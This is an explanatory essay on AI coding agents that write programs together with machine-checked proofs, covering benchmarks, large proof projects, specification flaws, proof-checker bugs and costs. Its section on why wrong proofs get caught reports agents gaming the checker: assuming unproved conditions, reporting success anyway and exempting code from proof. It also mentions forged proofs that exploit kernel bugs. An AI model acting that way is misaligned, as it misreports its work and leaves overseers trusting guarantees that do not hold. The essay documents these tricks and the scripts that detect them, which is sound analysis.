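AI can write the proof along with the program if somebody has stated exactly what the program must do. In September 2025, AI models could do this for many small programs, usually under 100 lines long. By late 2026, coding agents had proved theorems about a small operating system in 102 days and about a JavaScript engine in 29 days. Experts still decided what to prove, and for the operating system they also had to work out much of the proof's structure.

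### The repair loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word *vericoding* for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their models worked in a loop:

1. The model receives the specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script looks for forbidden shortcuts, and a proof checker tests the result.
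4. If either finds a fault, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Suppose a model writes the division program with the faulty loop test from the previous section, "while r > b". When the proof fails, the checker can give the model the facts proved about the end of the loop, including r ≤ b, and the missing condition, r < b. These two conditions differ only when r equals b, so the model can infer that the loop should have made one more pass in that case.

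*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary error message from the proof assistant Rocq often identifies the failing step but not what remained to be proved there. Rocq also stops at the first error. The paper's agent, also called RAIN, gives the model the missing information and collects errors from later parts of the proof. Together, these additions cut the cost of a proof by about a quarter.

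### Why a wrong proof gets caught

Faulty code often runs without an error message, but a proof checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura recommends keeping the core of the checker to a few thousand lines, so that people can examine all of it, and comparing it with independent versions.

This makes it safe to let a model keep trying. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) allowed an agent up to thirty retries per proof. A proof that passes on the thirtieth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first, whereas if a program passes a fixed set of tests only on the thirtieth attempt, the agent may have fitted it to those tests.

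But a model can also get past the checker by changing what it has to prove. Proof languages have commands for leaving a gap, such as "sorry" in Lean and "Admitted" in Rocq, which people use while a proof is unfinished. A model could use one of these, add a convenient assumption, or replace the theorem with an easier one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that couldn't prove some conditions, so it told the tool to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof.

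A script can catch most of these tricks. Zhou and colleagues' script rejects a proof if the theorem's wording has changed, the proof contains a gap, or the agent has added an assumption anywhere in the project. Philipp still relied on human review, because exempting code is sometimes legitimate, for instance where a program communicates over a network. A script also needs an original theorem to compare with. If the agent writes the theorem too, a person has to judge whether it means what it should.

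### The benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications, many of them translated by models from other languages or from ordinary descriptions. They tested nine models on those that passed quality checks, usually with five attempts per task.

| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
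| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but someone using a single model would have done noticeably worse. The Lean percentages also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, and the models together solved 42% of those.

The model has to do more work in some of the three languages than in others. Dafny and Verus pass many of the logical steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. Verus also requires a proof that numbers never get too big for the computer to store, which Dafny doesn't need because its integers have no upper limit. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did badly in Lean mainly because they had been trained on more Lean mathematics than Lean programs.

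Some of the successful solutions were proved against flawed specifications. When the researchers inspected a sample, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. On one group of tasks, giving the models an ordinary-language description along with the formal specification didn't help. That makes sense for a test that scores only the formal specification, but it also means the models didn't use the description to make up for a weak specification.

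The same researchers measured progress on an older test, in which the program already exists and the model only adds what the proof needs. In June 2024, one model succeeded on 68% of the tasks. Little more than a year later, the best single model reached 89%, which is a large improvement. The later figure rises to 96% when counting every task that at least one model solved.

### Agents on existing proof projects

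In 2026, Kan and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, on large proofs that experts had already written. They deleted the proofs from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory, but kept the statement of each lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a bigger one). They then asked the agent to prove each lemma again without access to the internet or the project's history.

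The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79% of them on the first attempt. This took about 380 hours of model time, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight of the lemmas in the regular-language library.

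Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the agent's versions differed from the originals. They also gave the agent 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and it proved all of them. This only partly addresses the concern, since Rocq proofs of similar lemmas were available. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on 100 theorems from a project that first appeared about a month after the release of the model they used. RAIN's attempts succeeded 93% of the time, and Claude Code's 88% with the same model.

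These proofs can be very cheap. On theorems that both RAIN and Claude Code could prove, RAIN cost an average of 1.4 cents per theorem with a small DeepSeek model. OpenAI's Codex, with the stronger GPT-5.4, cost about 62 cents and succeeded somewhat more often. Most of the theorems were fairly easy, though. In Zhou and colleagues' main sample, 89 of the 100 human-written proofs had at most 30 steps.

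In all these tests, experts had already found true statements, put them in a useful order and supplied the necessary definitions. The results are strong evidence that agents can write proofs once that work is done, but somebody who starts with a new program has to find the lemmas first.

### Four large projects

Researchers also had agents prove new theorems about whole programs.

| Program | Size | What the theorems establish | Reported effort |
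|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip, a compression library | – | Decompression restores the original data | About 660 agent sessions in two months |
| xv6, an operating system kernel | 6,657 lines | The console shows only permitted output | 102 days; 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| SafeJIT, a JavaScript engine | 6,476 lines | No input can crash it | 29 days; 485,000 lines of Lean |
| Security software in Ada/SPARK | 77,700 lines | Mostly that certain errors can't happen while it runs | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three parts |

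In the lean-zip project, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the widely used compression library zlib to Lean. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version and checked it against zlib's existing tests. It then proved the main theorem, that for any data under one gibibyte (about a billion bytes) and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. In February 2026 it was still working on a faster version and a proof that this version is equivalent to the first.

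De Moura recommends this last step more widely. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, so people do not have to write a specification in unfamiliar notation.

The main theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, and by itself it doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. zlib's tests provide some evidence about that. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) reports that agents contributed about 653 accepted changes between 19 February and 22 April. De Moura says they needed "minimal human guidance". Later testing of this compression program found errors only outside the proved part.

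**xv6** is a small Unix-like system used mainly for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how Claude Code agents proved a theorem about what a user can see on its console. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, and after power failures. The proof is about the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

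Ordinary tools generated about 330,000 of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and agents wrote the rest. That is about 190 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, though the xv6 proof also covers the processor's behaviour in detail and several small programs that run on the kernel. The project would have taken about seven person-months if both researchers had worked on it full time, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. But they could use Iris, which didn't exist when the seL4 team did its work. Their theorem doesn't establish that the system ever responds, or that one program can't learn another's secrets. Later proofs for seL4 do rule out such leaks.

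The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, when a program deleted a file, the kernel marked the file's record as free shortly before it had finished using the record. If another program created and deleted a file in that interval, the record was lost until the next restart. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to hit that interval.

Agents also made the proof easier to maintain. A small change to xv6 can alter machine code and break proofs throughout the kernel, but each time the researchers made such a change, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. That weakens the 1979 objection that proofs can't keep up with changing programs. Changes to the specifications took longer because they affected many proofs at once.

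Understanding exactly what the console theorem guarantees would require reading about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus the official model of the processor. Those definitions are about 70% as long as the kernel. Nearly two-thirds of the lines describe the machine, its devices and its memory, so they could be reused for other programs. The other 1,600 or so describe what the console may show for a handful of simple commands.

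A JavaScript engine runs the programs in web pages, and a fast one translates parts of them into machine code as they run. Attackers often break into browsers through mistakes in that translation. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), by a researcher at Microsoft, describes a small engine of this kind that AI agents both wrote and proved safe. The proof shows that, in its model of a Linux process, the engine never runs an illegal instruction or touches memory it shouldn't, whatever program it receives.

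The theorem doesn't establish that the engine gets the right answers. An engine that printed 5 for 2 + 2 would satisfy it, and so would one that always quit immediately. To check the answers, the project compares the engine's output on 11 test programs with that of Node.js, an established JavaScript system.

An agent wrote the first version of the engine in under two hours, and nearly all the remaining time went into the proofs and later features. The two proofs, each for a different kind of processor, are together about 75 times as long as the C code. Ebner wrote 182 prompts, of which 68 were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" But on the fifth day he noticed that the agent wasn't using separation logic, a method that lets a proof about one piece of memory ignore the rest. A person without his expertise probably wouldn't have noticed. The agent then had to convert about 28,000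 lines of proof to this method.

The project probably went faster than xv6 partly because it reused some of xv6's proof tools, and because the agents could change the engine when something was hard to prove, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich made their proof fit an existing kernel. SafeJIT's proofs were not yet public when Ebner described them, so outsiders couldn't run the checker themselves. An AI agent also wrote the paper from the project's records, at Ebner's direction.

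**Security software in Ada/SPARK.** Philipp works for the German security company secunet. His agents wrote encryption routines, software for secure connections and a chat client in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proof. A prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. The proof covers the correctness of the result for some routines, including AES encryption, but for most of the software it only rules out errors such as reading past the end of a list.

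Philipp estimates that using an AI agent cut the human time needed to write and prove a program by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one encryption method, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version, while Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agent, a factor of 40. Including the time for review and for writing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. He calls the comparison illustrative only, and it concerns a proof that certain errors can't happen, not a proof that the encryption gives the right result. It is good evidence that the human time fell a lot, but the factor could be very different for other software.

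### Where the agents got stuck

Kaashoek and Zeldovich give the most detailed account of what agents did badly. The agents could prove a function correct once it had a clear specification, but were poor at choosing the concepts for a specification. They described everything in the file system in terms of the contents of disk blocks, which made their specifications so long and fragile that they couldn't finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them define files, directories and a directory tree, and write the specifications in those terms.

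Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. The researchers then threw its work away and started again with a more precise goal, and three parts of the project took three rounds of this. They concluded that each time they hadn't fully understood the problem they were giving the agent. In total, their prompts were about three times as long as their paper, which is itself long.

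Other agents sometimes helped. One agent spent about two days revising a plan for part of the proof and kept finding new problems. The researchers had two more agents criticise the plan, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

The most worrying mistake was in a theorem that the checker correctly accepted. The theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained unfinished.

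### Proving a program, or checking each result

Sometimes it is easier to check each answer a program gives than to prove the program correct. If a program divides 17 by 5 and returns a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2, a second, small program can check that 3·5 + 2 = 17 and that 2 is less than 5. Only the checking program needs a proof, and the program that finds the answer can be complicated.

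Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, compared the two approaches. A coding agent built three optimisations, which are steps that make a compiled program faster or smaller. It built one version with a full proof, and another that was unproved but produced evidence for a proved checker to test each time the compiler ran. The compiler discards any change that fails the check.

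| Optimisation | Agent's time, each result checked | Agent's time, fully proved |
|---|---|---|
| Removing code that can never run | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes |
| Also removing values that nothing uses | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes |
| Calculating constants in advance | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes |

The fully proved versions took roughly ten times as much work as the checked ones. But the agent also had to extend the checker and its proof during the project, and counting that work reduces the ratio to between 3.5 and 4.3. This still excludes the work of building the original checker, which Rinard already had. So the checked approach saves the most work when one checker can serve many optimisations.

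To make the proofs easier, the agent repeatedly tried to reduce what the proved optimisations did, and chose slower methods. For the benchmark program that took longest to compile, the proved version of the third optimisation took almost ten times as long as the unproved version and its check combined. For the smallest programs, the proved version was faster because it needed no check afterwards. An agent that has to prove its code may therefore deliver a correct program that does less than its user wanted, or runs more slowly, unless the specification also covers how much the program must do and how fast.

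A runtime check on each new booking could enforce the clinic's no-overlap rule in the same way, so the rest of the booking code wouldn't need a proof of that rule.

### Where the theorems came from

All four projects started with much of the specification in place. lean-zip had a published file format and zlib's tests. xv6 had a working kernel, an official model of the processor, and two operating systems experts to formulate the theorem. SafeJIT's theorem required little knowledge of the engine's purpose, because people want almost any program to avoid corrupting its own memory. Philipp's agents worked from published standards and could test their software by connecting it to established programs.

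Smaller and unfinished projects follow the same pattern. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about parts of an existing compression library. People kept control of the specifications throughout the 1,595 agent sessions. CC describes a project to build and prove a version of the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. The project had reached about 1.8 million lines by May 2026, and its agents work through a fixed list of instructions whose behaviour others have already defined. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, is working with the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to prove Signal's protocol and the code that implements it.

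Philipp's chat client is the closest of these programs to an everyday application. It has windows and a keyboard-driven form, and can exchange messages through a public server, though Philipp calls it a prototype. The proofs show that much of it is free of run-time errors, but not that a message reaches the right person or appears in the right conversation. Philipp says that no proof condition can express whether the interface feels smooth or looks acceptable.

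A proof like this would do little for the clinic's booking page, because the page could show a patient's complaint to a stranger without any run-time error. An agent might well be able to prove that the page follows a rule such as "only the patient and the patient's doctor can read the reason for a visit". But the manager would first have to decide whether receptionists need to read it too. Somebody would also have to define "read" to cover the confirmation email, which might quote the reason and arrive in an inbox the patient shares with a relative.

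## What can still go wrong in a program that has been proved correct?

A proof shows that a program meets its formal specification, provided the proof's assumptions are true. A proved program can still fail if its specification allows wrong behaviour, if part of it has no proof, or if the proof checker, the compiled code or the description of the hardware is faulty. There are recent examples of each. These gaps are narrower than the ones testing leaves, and machines can help find most of them. But no machine can confirm that a specification matches what the user meant, and this matters most when an AI model writes the specification from a vague request.

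### Specifications that allow wrong answers

Expert reviewers rated as strong GPT-4's specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every number in the result to be in both lists and allowed no number to appear in the result twice, but it didn't require the result to include every number found in both lists. To require that, the specification needed to say that a number is in the result "if and only if" it is in both lists.

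Lahiri found this gap automatically in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). One test used the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5.

| Result | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [5, 4] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [6] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [4] | Accepted | Rejected |
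| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |

Lahiri's method tests the specification without running any program. A verifier first checks whether the specification accepts the right output for every test. If it does, the specification is sound on those tests. The tool then alters each right output in up to five ways, and measures how complete the specification is:

completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

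GPT-4's specification scored 0.6. When Lahiri applied the method to 64 specifications, the scores mostly agreed with the experts' ratings, but at least two more "strong" specifications turned out to be too weak. One, for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For the list 1, 4, 6, it would accept a million as well as the correct answer, 5.

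These scores depend on the tests and on how the tool alters the outputs. Somebody preparing the tests had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a specification for picking the odd numbers out of a list. It didn't require the numbers to stay in their original order, yet another method based on deliberate errors accepted it. Lahiri's alterations would miss that gap too, because they only drop or insert a number and never reorder the list. The tool in *MutDafny* (2025) alters the program instead of the output. If the proof still succeeds after a change that affects what the program does, the specification probably doesn't cover that behaviour.

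None of these methods can determine whether order should matter. [5, 4] may be just as good a list of the common elements as [4, 5], or the rest of the software may need them sorted. Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's mind.

Human-written specifications have similar faults. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used coding agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems with specifications people wrote in Lean. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases the mistake came from expressing the idea in Lean, such as writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". A rule that every number i is a position in the list *and* that the item there is positive can never be true, since most numbers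 aren't positions in the list. Claude Code still proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and it succeeded more often where the error had made the specification weaker.

### Code without a proof

lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and proved, is a good test of what happens at the edge of a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random or deliberately malformed inputs. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was proved, and then let Claude run 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory fault in the proved code.

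Some of the credit belongs to Lean, since ordinary Lean programs also avoid most memory faults. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory faults, while lean-zip's main theorem is about whether compressing and then decompressing data returns the original. So the experiment is encouraging, but it's only indirect evidence about that theorem.

The fuzzers crashed the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive contains a number giving the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip used that number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could therefore list a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the number first.

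The archive reader visibly had no theorems, but a project's records can also hide a gap. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the formal specification that the cryptographic library libcrux used for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The error had been there since the specification's first version in August 2024. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification should have exposed it, but according to Symbolic Software, the project's settings made the checker accept the relevant proof without checking it, while a status file recorded that part of the library as "yes/yes/yes". This is one side's account in a public dispute between Symbolic Software and libcrux's developers.

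### Faults in the runtime and the proof checker

A malformed ZIP file also exposed a worse fault, in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs use for basic tasks such as obtaining memory. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n, because it needs 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, sums that reach 2^64 start again from zero. If the file claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is

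24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23.

The program gets 23 bytes of memory and then copies the whole file into it. Attackers can often use an overflow like this to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so every proved Lean program that handled such data depended on a false assumption about the runtime. If the archive reader had compared the claimed size with the file's actual size, this file would not have caused the crash or the overflow.

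A fault in the proof checker can be even more serious, because the checker may accept a proof of something false. In Lean, a small core called the kernel checks every proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted Kumar's disproof and listed no extra assumptions.

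Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside other types, and the kernel had skipped some of the expressions when checking definitions of nested types. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that a hostile program could exploit this to make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another, and then prove that 0 = 1. In ordinary logic, any statement can be proved from a false one, so the kernel would then accept a proof of anything.

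Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to this bug. Lean's developers say they had a fix within an hour, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel now checks the expressions it used to skip.

Brossard took the episode as evidence that a second checker wasn't enough. A determined forger can exploit a different bug in each checker, but a second one is still worth having. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda didn't have the same bug. Kumar's proof exploited a separate bug in nanoda, which other people had already reported and its developers had only just fixed. The latest version of nanoda would presumably have caught the forgery.

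Nobody is likely to write such a proof by accident, since the attack, by Brossard's account, involved finding two expressions with the same hash, a short numerical fingerprint that the kernel relied on. But an AI agent trying hard to get a proof accepted might find such a proof. De Moura said of the forgery, "This is going to keep happening", because AI is good at exploiting bugs in kernels. The week before, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). Unlike Kumar's, that bug didn't affect people who used the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

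So far, review has been an easy second defence against bugs in the proof checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. The essay also records a wager on whether a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers within a year. Kumar had a commercial reason to make the point, since his company uses Candle, a proof checker that he and others have proved correct. Such a checker would still rely on something else, but its own code would no longer be the weakest part.

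### When the description doesn't match the machine

A proof about a program depends on a description of what the machine does. If the description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real machine. The xv6 theorem, for example, was about a disk that returned to its original contents at every restart.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean between the logical definition of a low-level function and its compiled code. The function cuts a piece out of a text. By its logical definition, a one-byte piece that starts at an extremely large position is empty, because the text ends long before that. The compiled function returned the whole text instead. So a program could display the whole text even though someone had correctly proved that it would display nothing.

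Lean has an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as part of a proof. Ordinary evaluation showed that one piece of text was empty, but the shortcut showed that it wasn't. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Anthropic's real Lean proof takes 13 million lines.

This was not a fault in the kernel. Anyone who uses the shortcut agrees to trust the compiler, and Lean lists that trust as an extra assumption of the proof. A reader can ask for the list, see the assumption and reject the proof, whereas Kumar's forgery had nothing suspicious on its list. The developers fixed the unsafe use of memory in about three hours and the mismatch itself within five days.

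### Are these gaps smaller than the ones testing leaves?

Supporters of formal verification can fairly reply that these failures are narrower than what testing leaves open. However many tests are run, some inputs remain untried, and nobody can say which of them will fail. With a proof, people can list where the remaining risks are: the specification, the code without theorems and the trusted base. Both faults in lean-zip were in these places, and CompCert's errors were also outside its proved parts.

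Much of the trusted base is shared, so one repair helps many programs. After developers fix a kernel, a computer can recheck every existing proof without anyone reworking it, as Brossard advises for important software. But sharing also spreads faults, and the runtime overflow affected far more programs than just lean-zip. Attackers can also work through the list of unproved parts as easily as reviewers can.

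Proofs of whole systems also expose many mistakes in the specifications of their parts. Suppose the clinic's booking page uses GPT-4's common-elements function to find times when both a doctor and a room are free, and somebody tries to prove that the page offers patients every such time. The proof fails because the function's specification would allow it to return an empty list, so they must then strengthen the specification. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in C programs, where a weak specification for one function causes proofs about its callers to fail. Work on the seL4 proof also exposed many specification errors.

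The outermost specification gets no such check, because no other proof depends on it. That may be why Claude Code could prove so many programs against CLEVER's flawed specifications, each of which described a single function that no other code used. People have to check a whole system's outermost specification by reading it, which for xv6 means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

### When AI also writes the specification

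If the user supplies only a vague request, an AI model may have to write the specification as well as the program and the proof. Models are now good at this for small tasks with clear descriptions. In the CLEVER audit, three coding agents wrote valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. The agents judged whether each specification was valid, but Sosso and colleagues inspected the work of the best agent and found its judgments reliable.

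In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 86.6% on a similar set of problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Their system first splits the description into separate requirements. For "find the most frequent element", one requirement covers what to do if two elements are equally frequent. The system then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs that the specification should reject. It records which requirement each test belongs to, so if a test fails, the model can repair just that part of the specification.

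The correct outputs for these tests come from a reference program, which is either supplied with the problem or written by a model. The clinic has no reference program, and one written by a model would contain the same guesses about patients and receptionists as the specification.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The best of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote acceptable Rocq specifications for 28% of 164 small tasks. But a specification counted as acceptable only if it came with machine-checked proofs that it accepted all the right outputs, and the same model could supply those proofs for only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written. The score therefore mostly measures how well the model could prove things in late 2025.

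Specifications are harder to get right when the source text is less tidy. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) took the rules about who could join 96 clinical trials and had language models separately write a formal specification of the numerical limits in each text and a program to apply them. A verifier then checked whether the two matched. When GPT-4.1 mini did both jobs, they matched 59.3% of the time. When the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini split the jobs, they matched 34.4% of the time, and in 42.7% of cases the two models gave conflicting limits for the same thing.

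The instructions probably explain part of the disagreement. The first model had to keep to the exact wording, while the second had to infer limits that the text only implied. The experiment shows that two reasonable ways of reading the same medical text often lead to different formal rules, but not that newer models are worse at reading.

Maji had first tried giving both models the same ready-made list of facts from each text. The specification and the program then matched at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, but any mistake in the list would have gone into both. When an agent writes the specification, the program and the proof from one vague request, success shows only that the agent was consistent, as it does when an agent writes its own tests.

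Models can also copy a program's mistakes into its specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write specifications from descriptions of programming-contest problems and people's solutions, without telling the models whether the solutions were right. If a solution is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong solutions. The true share may be higher, because they had turned off the models' extended reasoning and couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated specifications.

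With GPT-5.5's specifications, 33 of the 903 wrong solutions passed. In six of these, the specification was too weak to expose the mistake. In the other 27, it made the mistaken behaviour a requirement. Only 126 of the 500 right solutions passed. At these rates, if half of all programs were right to begin with, about 13% of the ones that passed would be wrong.

This problem also affects agents that write specifications for existing code. Their specifications describe what the code does, so if the clinic's page lets strangers cancel appointments, an accurate specification would include that as permitted behaviour. The agents' very high scores therefore don't show that the code does what it should. On 50 real C programs, Ma and colleagues' SpecAgent got 96.8% of its specifications right and covered 89.0% of what the reference specifications required. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, scored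 96.1% and 82.4%.

An agent can avoid copying the code's mistakes by writing the specification first, but it still has to turn the clinic manager's one sentence into exact rules. The manager probably can't read Dafny or Lean, but could judge examples, as TiCoder's users did. To find useful examples, the agent could borrow from Lahiri's altered outputs and look for behaviour that the specification accepts but a user might not. For the booking page, it could ask whether a receptionist should be able to read a patient's reason for a visit, since the draft rules allow it. If neither the agent nor the manager thinks of that example, the rule will stay as drafted and the proof will still succeed.

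## Which programs will get a precise specification, and who pays when the others fail?

Precise specifications will probably go first to small pieces of software that many other programs depend on, such as kernels, encryption libraries and code that controls who can read which records. Mistakes there are expensive, and what the software should do changes slowly. Most everyday applications will probably keep coming from ordinary-language requests even as proofs get cheaper, because somebody still has to decide what each application should do. The people who save money by skipping that work often don't bear the losses when the software fails. From 9 December 2026, European product liability law will make software makers pay for some of those losses, but not for a leak of private data in itself.

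### When precision pays

Kleppmann explains the rarity of formal verification in economic terms. For most systems, he argues, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. The same reasoning gives a rule for any kind of extra precision, which pays if

expected loss without it − expected loss with it > cost of the extra precision

Suppose a person-year costs $200,000. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, so it would cost $4 million, or about $460 for each of its 8,700 lines of C. At that price, a proof for a 2,000-line application such as the clinic's booking page would cost about $920,000. If AI makes proofs 20 to 40 times cheaper, as Philipp estimated for encryption software, the price falls to roughly $12 to $23 a line, or $23,000 to $46,000 for the application.

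Whether the clinic's page is worth that much depends on what a failure would cost. The following figures are invented for illustration:

- The page stays in use for five years.
- The chance of a serious leak of patient data is 5% a year.
- A leak costs the clinic and its patients $300,000 in total.
- A proof that the page follows its access rules would prevent 60% of leaks. The rest would come from stolen passwords, unproved code or rules nobody wrote.
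- Writing and checking the specification takes 20 working days at $800 a day, or $16,000.

The expected loss over five years is 5 × 0.05 × $300,000 = $75,000, and the proof would avoid 60% of that, or $45,000. At seL4's price, the specification and proof together would cost $936,000, far more than they would save. At the lower prices they would cost between $39,000 and $62,000, so they might or might not be worth the money.

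The clinic should also try cheaper steps first. Asking for production-ready code costs nothing, and in the experiment by Deng and colleagues it more than halved the rate at which known flaws came back. If such steps had already halved the expected loss, the proof would avoid only $22,500 in losses and would cost more than it saved. Galois' *a foundation for high-assurance solutions* similarly notes that formal methods range from easy to challenging, and recommends applying them to the components that matter most.

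### Will proofs really get that cheap?

The xv6 project suggests a similar cost. At the same rate, its seven person-months come to about $117,000, or $18 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines, not counting the cost of running the agents. But neither figure is easy to apply to a booking page.

Philipp's factor came from a weaker kind of proof than seL4's. The starting price is also doubtful, because Heiser estimated that proving a similar kernel with existing tools would take 6 person-years, or only about $138 a line. xv6's $18 a line is only about eight times cheaper than that.

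Applications also depend on browsers, databases and email services, and a proof about the whole system needs an exact description of each. Galois complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language and of how programs use memory. Proofs therefore combine well within one set of tools but rarely across several. Galois works on formal methods and would benefit from investment in them, but the complaint fits the evidence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an official model of their processor to start from, and a project without one would have to write its own.

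The specification may not get cheaper as fast as the proof, because somebody at the clinic still has to decide what the page should do. In the example, the specification accounts for less than 2% of the total cost at seL4's price, but 26% to 41% at the lower prices. Someone also has to maintain it. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* lists changes in the requirements, the program and the verification tools as reasons to update a specification.

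Kleppmann accepts that defining the specification will become the main difficulty, but considers it vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true, but once agents write the proofs cheaply, the comparison is little help in estimating how much the specification will cost.

The cost of running the agents may matter less. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) reports an experiment on five Rust components. Having an agent specify and verify its own code raised the cost of all five, to at most 2.89 times the cost without those steps, and to less than 1.4 times for three of them. Hickey used one model with three runs per condition, and warns that results may differ for larger programs.

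Hickey, who works at Google but wrote the paper independently, wants people to stop reading code and review only specifications. He estimates that this would save over 90% of their attention, and imagines a reviewer reading a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code. But the definitions behind xv6's theorem are about 70% as long as the kernel, so the saving could be far smaller for some programs. Hickey has designed an experiment on how easily people can read specifications in his preferred style, but for now he treats the question as open.

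### Three views of how people will state what they want

Kleppmann, Chlipala and the engineer Marc Brooker expect people to spend more time on what a program should do and less on how it does it. They disagree about how exactly people will have to describe what it should do.

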